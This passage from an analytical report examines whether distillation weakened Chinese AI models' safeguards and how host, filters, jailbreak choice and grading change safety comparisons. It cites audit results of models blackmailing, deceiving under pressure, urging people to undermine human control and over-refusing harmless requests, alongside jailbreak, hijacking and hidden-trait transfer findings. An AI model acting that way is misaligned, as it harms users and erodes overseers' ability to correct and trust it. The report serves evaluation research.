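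The strongest challenge to this line of work comes from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They repeated the animal experiment at many LoRA ranks and found that the effect rises and then falls as rank increases. The original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its responses. Students of a teacher that preferred wolves did so in 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA removed the effect.

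The animal preferences also depended on the system prompt. When a student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt was tested without it, its preference for wolves fell from 50% to 13% at LoRA rank 32. The team traced the effect largely to changes that LoRA made at the word "Qwen" in that prompt. Budathoki's students that trained without chat format likewise lost refusals on SORRY-Bench mainly when tested in the format they trained in. In both cases, a test in a different setting from training could miss what the student had learned.

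Calling the effect an "artifact" may still be too strong. Nief and colleagues tested small open-weight models and mostly harmless preferences, while Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The GPT results can't settle whether full training would remove the effect, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. König's and Dang's student models were all trained with LoRA or a variant of it, so neither study rules out that Nief's explanation also applies to unsafe behaviour.

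### From small students to frontier models

The loss of refusals probably carries over to frontier models better than the transfer of hidden traits does. Refusals that faded during ordinary training also faded when Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights, and the distilled R1, a 70-billion-parameter model released by a major developer, shows a similar loss. The evidence for hidden traits is weaker because passing them on may require both LoRA and a shared base model. A company that distils a rival's model into one it built itself is using a different base model.

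The students in the refusal experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, while the full R1 has about 685 billion. A larger student may be better at learning why a teacher refuses as well as when. The results don't show a clear trend with student size. The three larger students in Zhang's study still lost safety, but by very different amounts.

Automated graders add another uncertainty. Lee and colleagues used the same model, Llama Guard 3, to filter ThinkSafe's training data and to judge harmful responses, so the method may have partly optimised for that grader's judgements. Pathmanathan and Huang also used Llama Guard both to select training data and to score the results. Zhang and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-4o, against people on 300 responses. GPT-4o marked 150 as unsafe and the people marked 136. These totals are close, but the published figures pool the three student models,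 so readers can't tell whether GPT-4o was harsher on one of them.

Frontier developers usually follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. When Pathmanathan and Huang added a round that rewarded safety, the differences between teachers remained. Choosing the response least like the original model still reduced ASR by 22% to 48% after this training, so the original model's habits had survived. But a frontier developer can spend far more on this stage, and can reward either safety or skill. Lee and colleagues warn that training for reasoning can weaken refusals.

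Nearly all of these experiments also started with a model that already refused harmful requests, and measured how much of that behaviour it lost. If a developer instead distils into its own new model before any safety training, that model has few refusals to lose. Its safety would then depend mainly on how the developer trains it afterwards, which none of these experiments varied at frontier scale.

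## Did challengers' own use of distillation cause their safety gaps?

Distillation may have weakened the safety of some challengers' models, but no published study appears to have measured by how much. American companies and officials have made often detailed accusations that most of the Chinese challengers secretly trained on American models' output. They have offered much less evidence that this made the models unsafe, and some test results suggest otherwise.

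### What Anthropic reported

In its February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three allegedly went through resellers, who spread the requests across many accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the developer sought |
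|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, image understanding |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe versions of sensitive questions |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and other traces, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own services. It also says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These details make the accusation credible, but the post includes no logs or account records that an outsider could check.

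Anthropic does not report that any of the three companies tried to copy how Claude refuses harmful requests. The closest case is DeepSeek, which allegedly had Claude rewrite questions about dissidents and party leaders into harmless ones. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek used these to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects. If so, DeepSeek used distillation to add a restriction it wanted.

The accusations have since grown. In its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic counted campaigns by seven Chinese labs and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Moonshot's total for the same months was more than 23 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic also says Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's.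 A safety test run through Moonshot's own service could therefore have partly measured Claude.

The same month, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematic distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies said that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, and that DeepSeek had targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok.

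### The replies

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

The Chinese government has responded to the distillation accusations on the challengers' behalf. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies distil from Chinese models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use around the world. It is odd to both deny a practice and defend it as normal, but both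 positions concern ownership rather than safety.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying it trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books, without model-written data. DeepSeek added that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

DeepSeek's statement is compatible with Anthropic's because it covers only pre-training, the first stage, and the reasoning and grading that Anthropic describes are more useful in later stages. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek no credit on disclosure of how it acquired its data, partly because the company hadn't fully explained what it used to turn V3 into R1.

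### "Lack necessary safeguards"

In its February post, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". A few sentences later it made the weaker claim that such models are "unlikely to retain" them. In September it wrote that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". Anthropic gave no refusal rate, attack success rate or comparison with a model trained without Claude's output for any of these claims.

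Distillation does not transfer system-level safeguards, because collecting Claude's answers does not copy its filters. But an open-weight model lacks such filters whether or not its developer used distillation.

Refusals trained into the model are a harder case. In the controlled experiments, students sometimes picked up a teacher's refusals, but only when the training data contained some. A company collecting millions of coding answers would collect few refusals and have good reason to discard them. Its model would then probably refuse less often than before, as the small students did after training on harmless answers.

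A White House memo of April 2026 went further than Anthropic. It claimed that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). "Strip" describes the process poorly, because a student model starts without the teacher's safeguards and its developer only has to leave out safety training.

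To know whether distillation caused a gap, a tester would need this difference:

effect of distillation = ASR of the released model − ASR of the same model trained identically, but without the distilled data

Outsiders can measure the first term. The second requires a model that, as far as anyone knows, none of the accused companies has built.

### MiniMax-M2

MiniMax is the hardest case to reconcile with Anthropic's claim. It accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges in the February post, yet three months earlier Holistic AI's *What We Learned from Red Teaming* had reported that MiniMax-M2 did as well as Claude and GPT on safety. Holistic AI gave each model about 300 harmful, borderline and neutral prompts and measured how often it responded safely and how often it resisted jailbreaks. The table inverts both figures so that lower is safer.

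| Model | Unsafe responses | ASR with jailbreaks | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to the developer in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | under 1% | 0% | over 13 million |
| Claude 4.5 | under 1% | 0% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | under 1% | 3% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 6% | 13% | over 150,000 |
| Qwen3 VL 32B (Alibaba) | 6% | 16% | none reported |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 19% | 58% | over 3.4 million |
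| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 13% | 68% | none reported |

Of the three companies in the February post, MiniMax had the highest reported distillation volume and DeepSeek the lowest. MiniMax still did best on safeguards, and Moonshot did worst. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern in either direction, but the result shows that a company accused of heavy distillation can produce a model that refuses harmful requests.

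Holistic AI says it used only a subset of its framework for the test, though *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) called the test comprehensive. Holistic AI also doesn't say how many of the 300 prompts were jailbreaks. If there were 100, MiniMax-M2's true attack success rate could be as high as about 4%, and its lead over GPT-4.5 could easily be chance, though its lead over Kimi K2 could not.

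Holistic AI ends its article by offering its governance software to companies that want to use Chinese models. A finding that those models are promising but uneven could help sell that software. This is no reason to dismiss the result, but it deserves little weight until another tester repeats it.

It is also unclear how much Claude output went into M2. Anthropic didn't name the model MiniMax was training when Anthropic caught the campaign, and it may have been a later model than M2. MiniMax may also have used Claude mainly to write training tasks, which would pass on less of Claude's behaviour than copying its answers. Even if M2 learned heavily from Claude, it might have been even safer otherwise, or MiniMax might have repaired any resulting damage with its own safety training.

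The US agencies accuse Z.ai of large-scale distillation, yet its GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests. In a 2026 test by the cloud company Ubicloud, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 effectively tied with Claude on well-known safety benchmarks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78.9 against 93.6 for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra. CAISI found K2.6 weaker than GLM-5.2, so the well-known benchmarks Ubicloud used may overstate K2.6's safety.

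### Weak models from companies nobody accused

Some developers not named in these accusations have safety gaps just as large. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores on HarmBench, where 1 is the safest. Grok 4 scored 0.40, below DeepSeek-R1 at 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0.66, far behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.92) and GPT-5 (0.98). In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, the worst-case safety score under attack was 82% for GPT-5.2, 12% for ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and 4% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

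A company may have distilled a rival's model even if no one has accused it of doing so. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents and found that distillation from American models had spread into mainstream industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Still, weak safeguards at Google and Meta suggest that a developer's safeguards can be weak for reasons other than distillation.

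Open release may explain more of the safety gaps than distillation does. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports tests of 72 models as controllers of a robot that looks after patients. The median rate of safety violations was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. The models' age and size may account for part of that difference.

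OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is a better comparison, because OpenAI also makes some of the safest closed models. In one set of agent tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), it carried out 70.0% of harmful requests from its user and followed 32.8% of planted instructions. It was much less safe than every closed model tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But open weights can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss did well in CAISI's jailbreak test.

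### Did Claude's filters limit Kimi K3?

The Decoder has suggested that distillation explains a different gap, the one in hacking skill. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but trailed the best American models by a wide margin on exploit development. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so if Moonshot built K3 largely on Claude's answers, it would have collected plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit work, and K3 would be weak at exploit development as a result.

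It is uncertain how much K3 learned from Claude. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. ASCII's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) noted that Fable had been public for only 15 days when K3 appeared, which left little time to collect the data and train on it. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) also pointed to the lack of evidence.

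Some circumstantial evidence supports the accusation. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. Distillation could explain this, but so could training on web pages full of Claude's writing, which is how DeepSeek says OpenAI's answers reached V3. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, which would avoid the timing problem.

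Even if K3 did learn mostly from Claude, three findings count against the filter explanation:

- Anthropic says its own research found that distilled models can gain dangerous hacking and biology skills even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. It hasn't published the data, but this finding makes its own filters look less effective, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate it.
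- GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits in Anthropic's tests nearly as often as Claude Mythos did. If the US agencies are right that Z.ai distilled Claude and GPT on a large scale, the filters didn't keep its models from becoming good at hacking.
- CAISI singled out hacking and mathematics as subjects in which Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking had improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1. No safety filter blocks mathematics.

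K3's general benchmark scores may also overstate its ability, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's seem to have done. If so, there would be a smaller gap to explain. Anthropic could test the effect of Claude's filters directly by distilling two copies of one student model from Claude, one with the filters on and one with them off, and comparing their exploit scores.

If The Decoder is right, Claude's filters made K3 less dangerous by keeping it from learning a skill. But they did not make it refuse offensive tasks, since it attempted the ones it was given.

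### What else could explain the gaps

Several explanations compete with distillation, and more than one may be true of the same model.

| Explanation | Evidence so far | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation weakened refusals | Small students often lost refusals | The same large model trained with and without the distilled data |
| Less safety training | DeepSeek used safety rewards only late in R1's training | How much safety training each developer does, and ASR before and after it |
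| No outer filters | DeepSeek's own filter stopped most jailbreaks of R1 | American models tested for misuse with their filters off |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | R1 was less safe than V3 in DeepSeek's jailbreak test, but safer in Zhou and colleagues' | ASR of saved versions from before and after this stage |
| Different priorities | GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but helped build exploits | Each developer's written rules on what to refuse, and tests scored against them |

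Missing filters probably explain a good part of the jailbreak gap, but not the hijacking gap. Claude and GPT models still resisted best in the hijacking competition, where providers had been asked to turn filters off. Training is therefore the likelier cause of the hijacking gap, but the competition results don't show whether challengers lacked safety training or distillation made their models less safe.

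Developers keep saved versions of their models from each stage of training, and testing these would resolve most of the entries in the table. If a model refused harmful requests well before it trained on Claude's answers and badly afterwards, distillation would be the likely cause. If it had never refused them well, the developer hadn't taught it to.

Anthropic's countermeasures may not give outsiders a clear test of whether distillation from Claude weakened Chinese models' refusals. International Business Times UK reports that, on early evidence, the company's new defences cut the data that distillers could harvest by about 90% to 99%. If distillation from Claude had been weakening refusals, the next Chinese models should refuse more reliably. But DeepSeek and Moonshot have reportedly turned to GPT-6 Astra instead, a claim that rests largely on anonymous sources. If they did, a change in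 their models' refusals would be weak evidence about distillation, because the models would still be learning from another company's model.

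## How much do the results depend on the version, host and attack tested?

The choice of version, host and attack can change which model looks safer. In August 2026 an auditor tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in two set-ups, and K3 tried to persuade people to undermine human control in 7% of runs in one and 95% in the other. Many of the measured gaps between companies are smaller than this 88-point difference.

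### Filters on and filters off

For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI switched off the American models' filters in the capability tests and left them on in the hijacking and misuse tests. The capability tests therefore measured what the models can do without external filters, which matters if someone steals a model or a trusted customer misuses it, while the other tests measured what an ordinary user can get out of them.

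The measured gap between a filtered incumbent and an unfiltered challenger combines two effects:

measured gap = (challenger's ASR − incumbent's ASR without filters) + (incumbent's ASR without filters − incumbent's ASR with filters)

The measured gap combines the difference between the models themselves with the effect of the incumbent's filters. NIST found that DeepSeek complied with 94% of test requests and the American models with 8%. If the American models would have complied with 30% without filters, 64 points of the 86-point gap would come from the models and 22 from the filters. If they would have complied with 8% with or without filters, all 86 points would come from the models.

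To separate the effect of the filters from that of the model itself, a tester would have to run the misuse requests on the incumbents with their filters off. This is practical because CAISI already had access to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without filters for its capability tests. The organisers of the hijacking competition also asked providers for access without filters.

Even this comparison would be imperfect. A developer that relies on a filter to block hacking requests has less reason to train its model to refuse them, so the model may look worse without the filter than one the developer meant to release without one.

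| Incumbent's filters | Challenger's filters | Question answered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | None | What can a user get from the hosted incumbent and the downloaded challenger? | CAISI's misuse and hijacking tests of GLM-5.2 |
| Off | None | How do the models themselves compare? | The hijacking competition |
| On | On | How do the companies' services compare? | DeepSeek's test of R1 with its filter |

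Versions of the same model can have different safeguards. Baptista and Chen describe Anthropic's Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards removed, available only to vetted organisations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a hundredfold spread in attack costs, with Fable 5 among the two most expensive models to attack. A test of Mythos on hacking requests could give a very different result.

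### Kimi K3 in two set-ups

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) ran the same tests on one challenger model through two hosts. This makes it useful even though it is small and unreviewed. One person at Anzen Research carried out the audit, and Moonshot had not yet replied when it was published.

Agarwal tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter active and the model's step-by-step reasoning on. The second test used the official weights on a third-party host, with no filter and reasoning off. Agarwal also tested three other models for comparison.

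| Measure | K3, Moonshot's service | K3, third-party copy | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% | 13% | 0% | 98% |
| Honesty under pressure (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% | – | – | – |
| Attempts to persuade people of plainly harmful ideas | 0% | 58% | – | – | – |
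| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% | – | – | – |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% | – | – | – |

K3 blackmailed less often than GPT-4o on Moonshot's service but more often in the third-party copy. With 100 runs per set-up, chance could explain part of each difference from GPT-4o, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between the two versions of K3. K3 was also more honest than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Moonshot's service, but only about as honest as GPT-4o in the third-party copy.

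Because the host, the filter and the reasoning all changed together, the audit can't show which mattered. Agarwal attributes the changes in honesty and blackmail mainly to reasoning and the change in refusals to the filter. That is plausible, since a filter can block a reply but can't make it more honest. Checking it would take at least one more set-up, such as the unfiltered copy with reasoning switched on. The blackmail figures of 22% and 26% are also reported inconsistently. The main text presents them as two ways of grading the same runs, while the appendix labels them as the spread between the two set-ups.

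Moonshot's filter often returned an empty reply, which the test counted as a refusal. In this test, the filter raised refusals of unsafe requests by about 12 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 66. A tester who used only unsafe requests would have reported that K3 refused 98% of them and missed the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

Moonshot's filter may also block more in some subjects than in others. It returned empty replies to 93% of the biology questions in a multiple-choice knowledge test that Agarwal treated as benign. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights were public, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

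Filters can distort an incumbent's results too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4% on the same biology test, about the score expected from guessing with four options per question. Filters had blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, and the model scored 65.1% on the rest.

A host also chooses how to run the weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed format that uses less memory, because Z.ai appeared to serve the model that way. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test, which is good evidence that compression hadn't damaged the model's abilities. It couldn't check safety this way because Z.ai had published no safety scores.

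### The best attack for each model

A jailbreak that defeats one model may fail on another, so the result of a test that uses a single jailbreak depends partly on whether that jailbreak happens to suit the model.

| Model | Jailbreak 1 | Jailbreak 2 | Jailbreak 3 | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 15% | 50% |

Testing with only jailbreak 1 would make model B look less safe by 45 points, while testing with only jailbreak 2 would make model A look less safe by 40. Using the most successful jailbreak against each model makes A look slightly less safe. CAISI took this approach with its 30 public jailbreaks. It is closer to what an attacker would do, since someone who wants help from one model doesn't care whether the method works on others.

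DeepSeek V4 Pro can look safe or unsafe depending on the attack. Agarwal sent every model the same 313 adversarial prompts from StrongREJECT and scored the responses from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. V4 Pro scored best at 0.032, just ahead of K3 (0.048) and GPT-4o (0.053), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored worst at 0.203. But FAR.AI's jailbreaks had succeeded against V4 Pro 98% to 100% of the time.

The gap also depends on how many attacks the tester tries. FAR.AI found that 6.3% of its random attacks worked reliably on Grok 4.5 in at least one subject, compared with 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap of 4.5 points. A tester who tried 30 random attacks would have an 86% chance of finding a reliable one for Grok and a 42% chance for Gemini (1 − 0.937³⁰ and 1 − 0.982³⁰), a gap of 44 points. With 300 attacks, both chances are above 99% and the gap almost disappears. All three results would be correct,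 but for attackers who make different numbers of attempts.

### Thirty tries at the same request

Repeated attempts would shrink the ratio between the models' rates in CAISI's test with two-factor login codes but barely change the difference. With NIST's jailbreak rates of 8% and 94%, repeated attempts would shrink the difference too, because the higher rate can rise by only 6 percentage points. If the attempts are independent, the model with the 8% rate would comply at least once in 30 attempts 92% of the time (1 − 0.92³⁰).

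| Tries | Model at 8% per try | Model at 94% per try | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 94% | 86 points |
| 5 | 34% | nearly 100% | 66 points |
| 10 | 57% | nearly 100% | 43 points |
| 30 | 92% | nearly 100% | 8 points |

By this calculation, the gap nearly disappears for someone willing to try 30 times. The stronger model still takes that person more time to break, and it stops the many people who give up after a refusal or two.

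The tries are seldom independent, however, because requests differ. A model that complies with 8% of requests may have an 8% chance of complying with each one, or it may always comply with 8% of them and never with the rest. A tester who makes each request once can't tell these cases apart, but their results after 30 tries are very different.

| What lies behind an average of 8% | After 1 try | After 30 tries |
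|---|---|---|
| Every request has an 8% chance | 8% | 92% |
| Half the requests have a 16% chance, half have none | 8% | 50% |
| The model always complies with 8% of requests and never with the others | 8% | 8% |

The top row is therefore the highest possible figure for that average, as long as the attacker repeats the same kind of attempt. Real results tend to be lower, as they were when CAISI repeated its early hijacking attacks.

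Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because instead of repeating the same attack they can study each refusal and tailor the next attempt to the model, as testers did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On a hosted service, the provider may cut off an attacker who keeps trying. Agarwal lost access to OpenAI's service during the audit after sending it questions from the biology test and other sensitive material to answer or grade. OpenAI let the requests through but later revoked the account's key, citing prohibited biological use. An attacker might open another account, but losing access makes 30 tries harder than the formula assumes. Nobody can cut off someone who runs K3 or GLM-5.2 on their own computers, so repeated attempts help attackers most when the weights are open.

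### What the grader counts

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 on how often it fully complied and on the share of relevant keywords in each response, and these two scores can rank models differently. Suppose model A fully complies with 30% of requests and its answers contain 80% of the keywords, while model B fully complies with 60% but its answers contain only 30%. If refusals contain no keywords, A's responses contain 24% of the keywords on average and B's contain 18%. A is then more dangerous by keyword share, even though B is twice as dangerous by compliance.

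A score that counts only "fully compliant" answers can miss one that omits a single step. A keyword score can give credit to wrong answers and to refusals that repeat the question's terms. Checking accuracy would take an expert in the subject, which is expensive.

Graders also make plain mistakes. Agarwal read 100 of K3's transcripts by hand and found that K3 said in every one that it was being tested. GPT-5.4 found such statements in 93 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 73, so the choice of grader alone would have moved the result by 20 points. Agarwal attributes the misses to the software cutting the transcripts at 6,000 characters, so the graders probably never saw some of the statements.

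It is hard to say how good those graders are, because every transcript in the sample had the same correct answer. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's κ, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The human said yes every time and GPT-5.4 said yes 93% of the time, so their 93% agreement is what chance alone would produce, and κ is zero. Agarwal used a different measure, twice the observed agreement minus one, which gives 0.86 for GPT-5.4 and 0.46 for Sonnet. The sample has no transcript in which K3 failed to recognise the test, so neither measure can show how often the graders would wrongly say that it had. An auditor needs that false-positive rate as well as the false-negative rate to correct a measured rate.

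### Terrorism requests across 27 models

The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026, shows how several of these choices affect results. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses of AI (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up.

The models refused fully 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, the model opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, which the benchmark calls hedged compliance. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The same responses therefore support three failure rates:

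| What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Any response that doesn't open with a refusal | 28% |
| Any response with usable help beyond a web search | about 33% |
| Any response that isn't a full refusal | 43% |

Software that looks for refusal phrases at the start of a response would probably report a figure close to the one in the top row. A tester who used it and one who counted everything short of a full refusal would differ by 15 points, even if they agreed about every response.

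The wording of the request affected the results more than the grading did. When the testers changed only a request's stated purpose, from openly harmful to research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. CAISI gave its 30 hacking requests an openly malicious purpose, so its rates for GLM-5.2 and the other models are probably closer to the lower figure.

The subject of the request mattered even more. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and buying firearms. The same models would have looked far safer on a benchmark made up mostly of explosives questions. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that refusal training needs to go beyond the most recognisable threats.

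Claude and Falcon3, a family of small models from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with MiniMax close behind. With roughly 90 responses per model, chance could move a model's failure rate by up to ten points either way, so the order at the top is uncertain. Falcon3 may also have ranked well because it is less capable, since a weak model gives less usable help even when it complies. MiniMax's result modestly supports Holistic AI's finding that MiniMax-M2 did as well as Claude and GPT, although the announcement doesn't say which MiniMax model was tested.

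Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom, and Tech Against Terrorism says that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. The only models below or beside Mistral's were two open models modified to remove their safety training, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If all 27 models had the same number of prompts, counting only models as their developers released them would lower the share of responses that weren't full refusals from 43% to about 39%.

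### What happens after the test

A developer can change a hosted model the day after a test. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a study in which researchers asked popular chatbots for help planning attacks. Afterward, Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. If so, the published rates for those chatbots may no longer apply. Outsiders can't easily check because they can't rerun the old version.

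Anyone can repeat a test on the same open-weight model years later, but the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber ability of K3.1 Pro, but that didn't change the copies of K3 already in circulation. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, and DeepSeek can't withdraw the model those hackers have.

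A developer's rules for its own service also don't cover downloaded copies of the model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it would limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai can control who uses those functions on its own servers, but it can't verify people who run the weights on their own computers.

Headline figures sometimes combine results from released and altered versions of a model. For example, Fasano and colleagues reported a range of 64% to 100% for attacks on GLM-5.3's safeguards, but the 100% came from a copy whose weights Anthropic had altered to weaken its refusals, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The range to compare with other jailbreak rates is therefore 64% to 92%.

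People who have a model's weights can remove its refusals and keep most of its abilities. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports this of a copy of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic altered. Tests that use only prompts therefore give a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model.

The lower bound changes how to interpret a comparison between open-weight models. GLM-5.2 refused more than DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2.6, which matters for people who use the models unmodified. But those refusals offer little protection against someone prepared to alter the weights, and in that case the more capable model is more dangerous.

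Hijacking is different because the victim chooses the model. A business that installs GLM-5.2 as an agent has no reason to remove its defences, and an outsider who plants instructions in an email can't change the model's weights. CAISI's hijacking results for GLM-5.2 therefore describe the copy an attacker would face, unless the business has altered the model.

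## Can the organisations that publish these comparisons be relied on?

The organisations' figures mostly hold up, but their headlines and choice of models deserve more suspicion. Nearly every tester gains something from the result. CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to lead, and security companies sell the protections they report missing. These interests seem to affect the figures least, since other testers have contradicted few of them. They have more influence on which models a tester compares, which results it publishes under a company's name and how strongly it words the conclusion.

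### CAISI and its reference models

According to NIST's DeepSeek announcement, CAISI's mandate includes assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition in AI. CAISI is also the American industry's main contact in the government. It is therefore required to look for weaknesses in foreign models, and it has a reason to stay on good terms with American developers, because it needs their cooperation to test their models with the filters off.

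In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The agency's figures are less one-sided. In a table that CAISI published in December 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 beat Claude Opus 4 on two sets of competition mathematics, by 86% to 82% and by 78% to 67%, although GPT-5 beat both. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks. CAISI would be unlikely to publish these results if it were bending its findings to suit the Secretary.

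CAISI's 2026 reports are more reserved. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no statement from a minister and no section on political content, and it says the model "appears potentially more robust" than other Chinese models against hijacking and jailbreaks. Some of the change in tone reflects better results, so stronger evidence of fairness is that CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests after finding that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but disputed how close the model came to Claude.

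CAISI's choice of comparison is harder to defend. The only American models in its safety tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 came from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose safeguards were much stronger than Google's and xAI's in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests. CAISI's safety findings about "U.S. models" therefore describe the best-safeguarded American models, and GLM-5.2 might have matched or beaten Gemini or Grok on some of the same tests. CAISI accessed the American models through ordinary cloud services and could have accessed Google's and xAI's the same way.

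A second government has confirmed only part of CAISI's findings. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI didn't measure a gap in safeguards, but UK AISI's separate tests support the finding that GLM-5.2 rarely refuses offensive hacking work.

A wider group of governments might be a more neutral judge. The *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists nine participants, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, but neither the United States nor China. The exercise covered data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks by AI agents, but its stated purpose was to improve testing methods.

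### China's own ratings

CAISI's nearest Chinese counterpart is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In July 2025 it released ratings of 15 models on the safety and security of their coding. The ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, summarises the results in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Nine of the models were Qwen models from Alibaba, four were GLM models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two were from DeepSeek.

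| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
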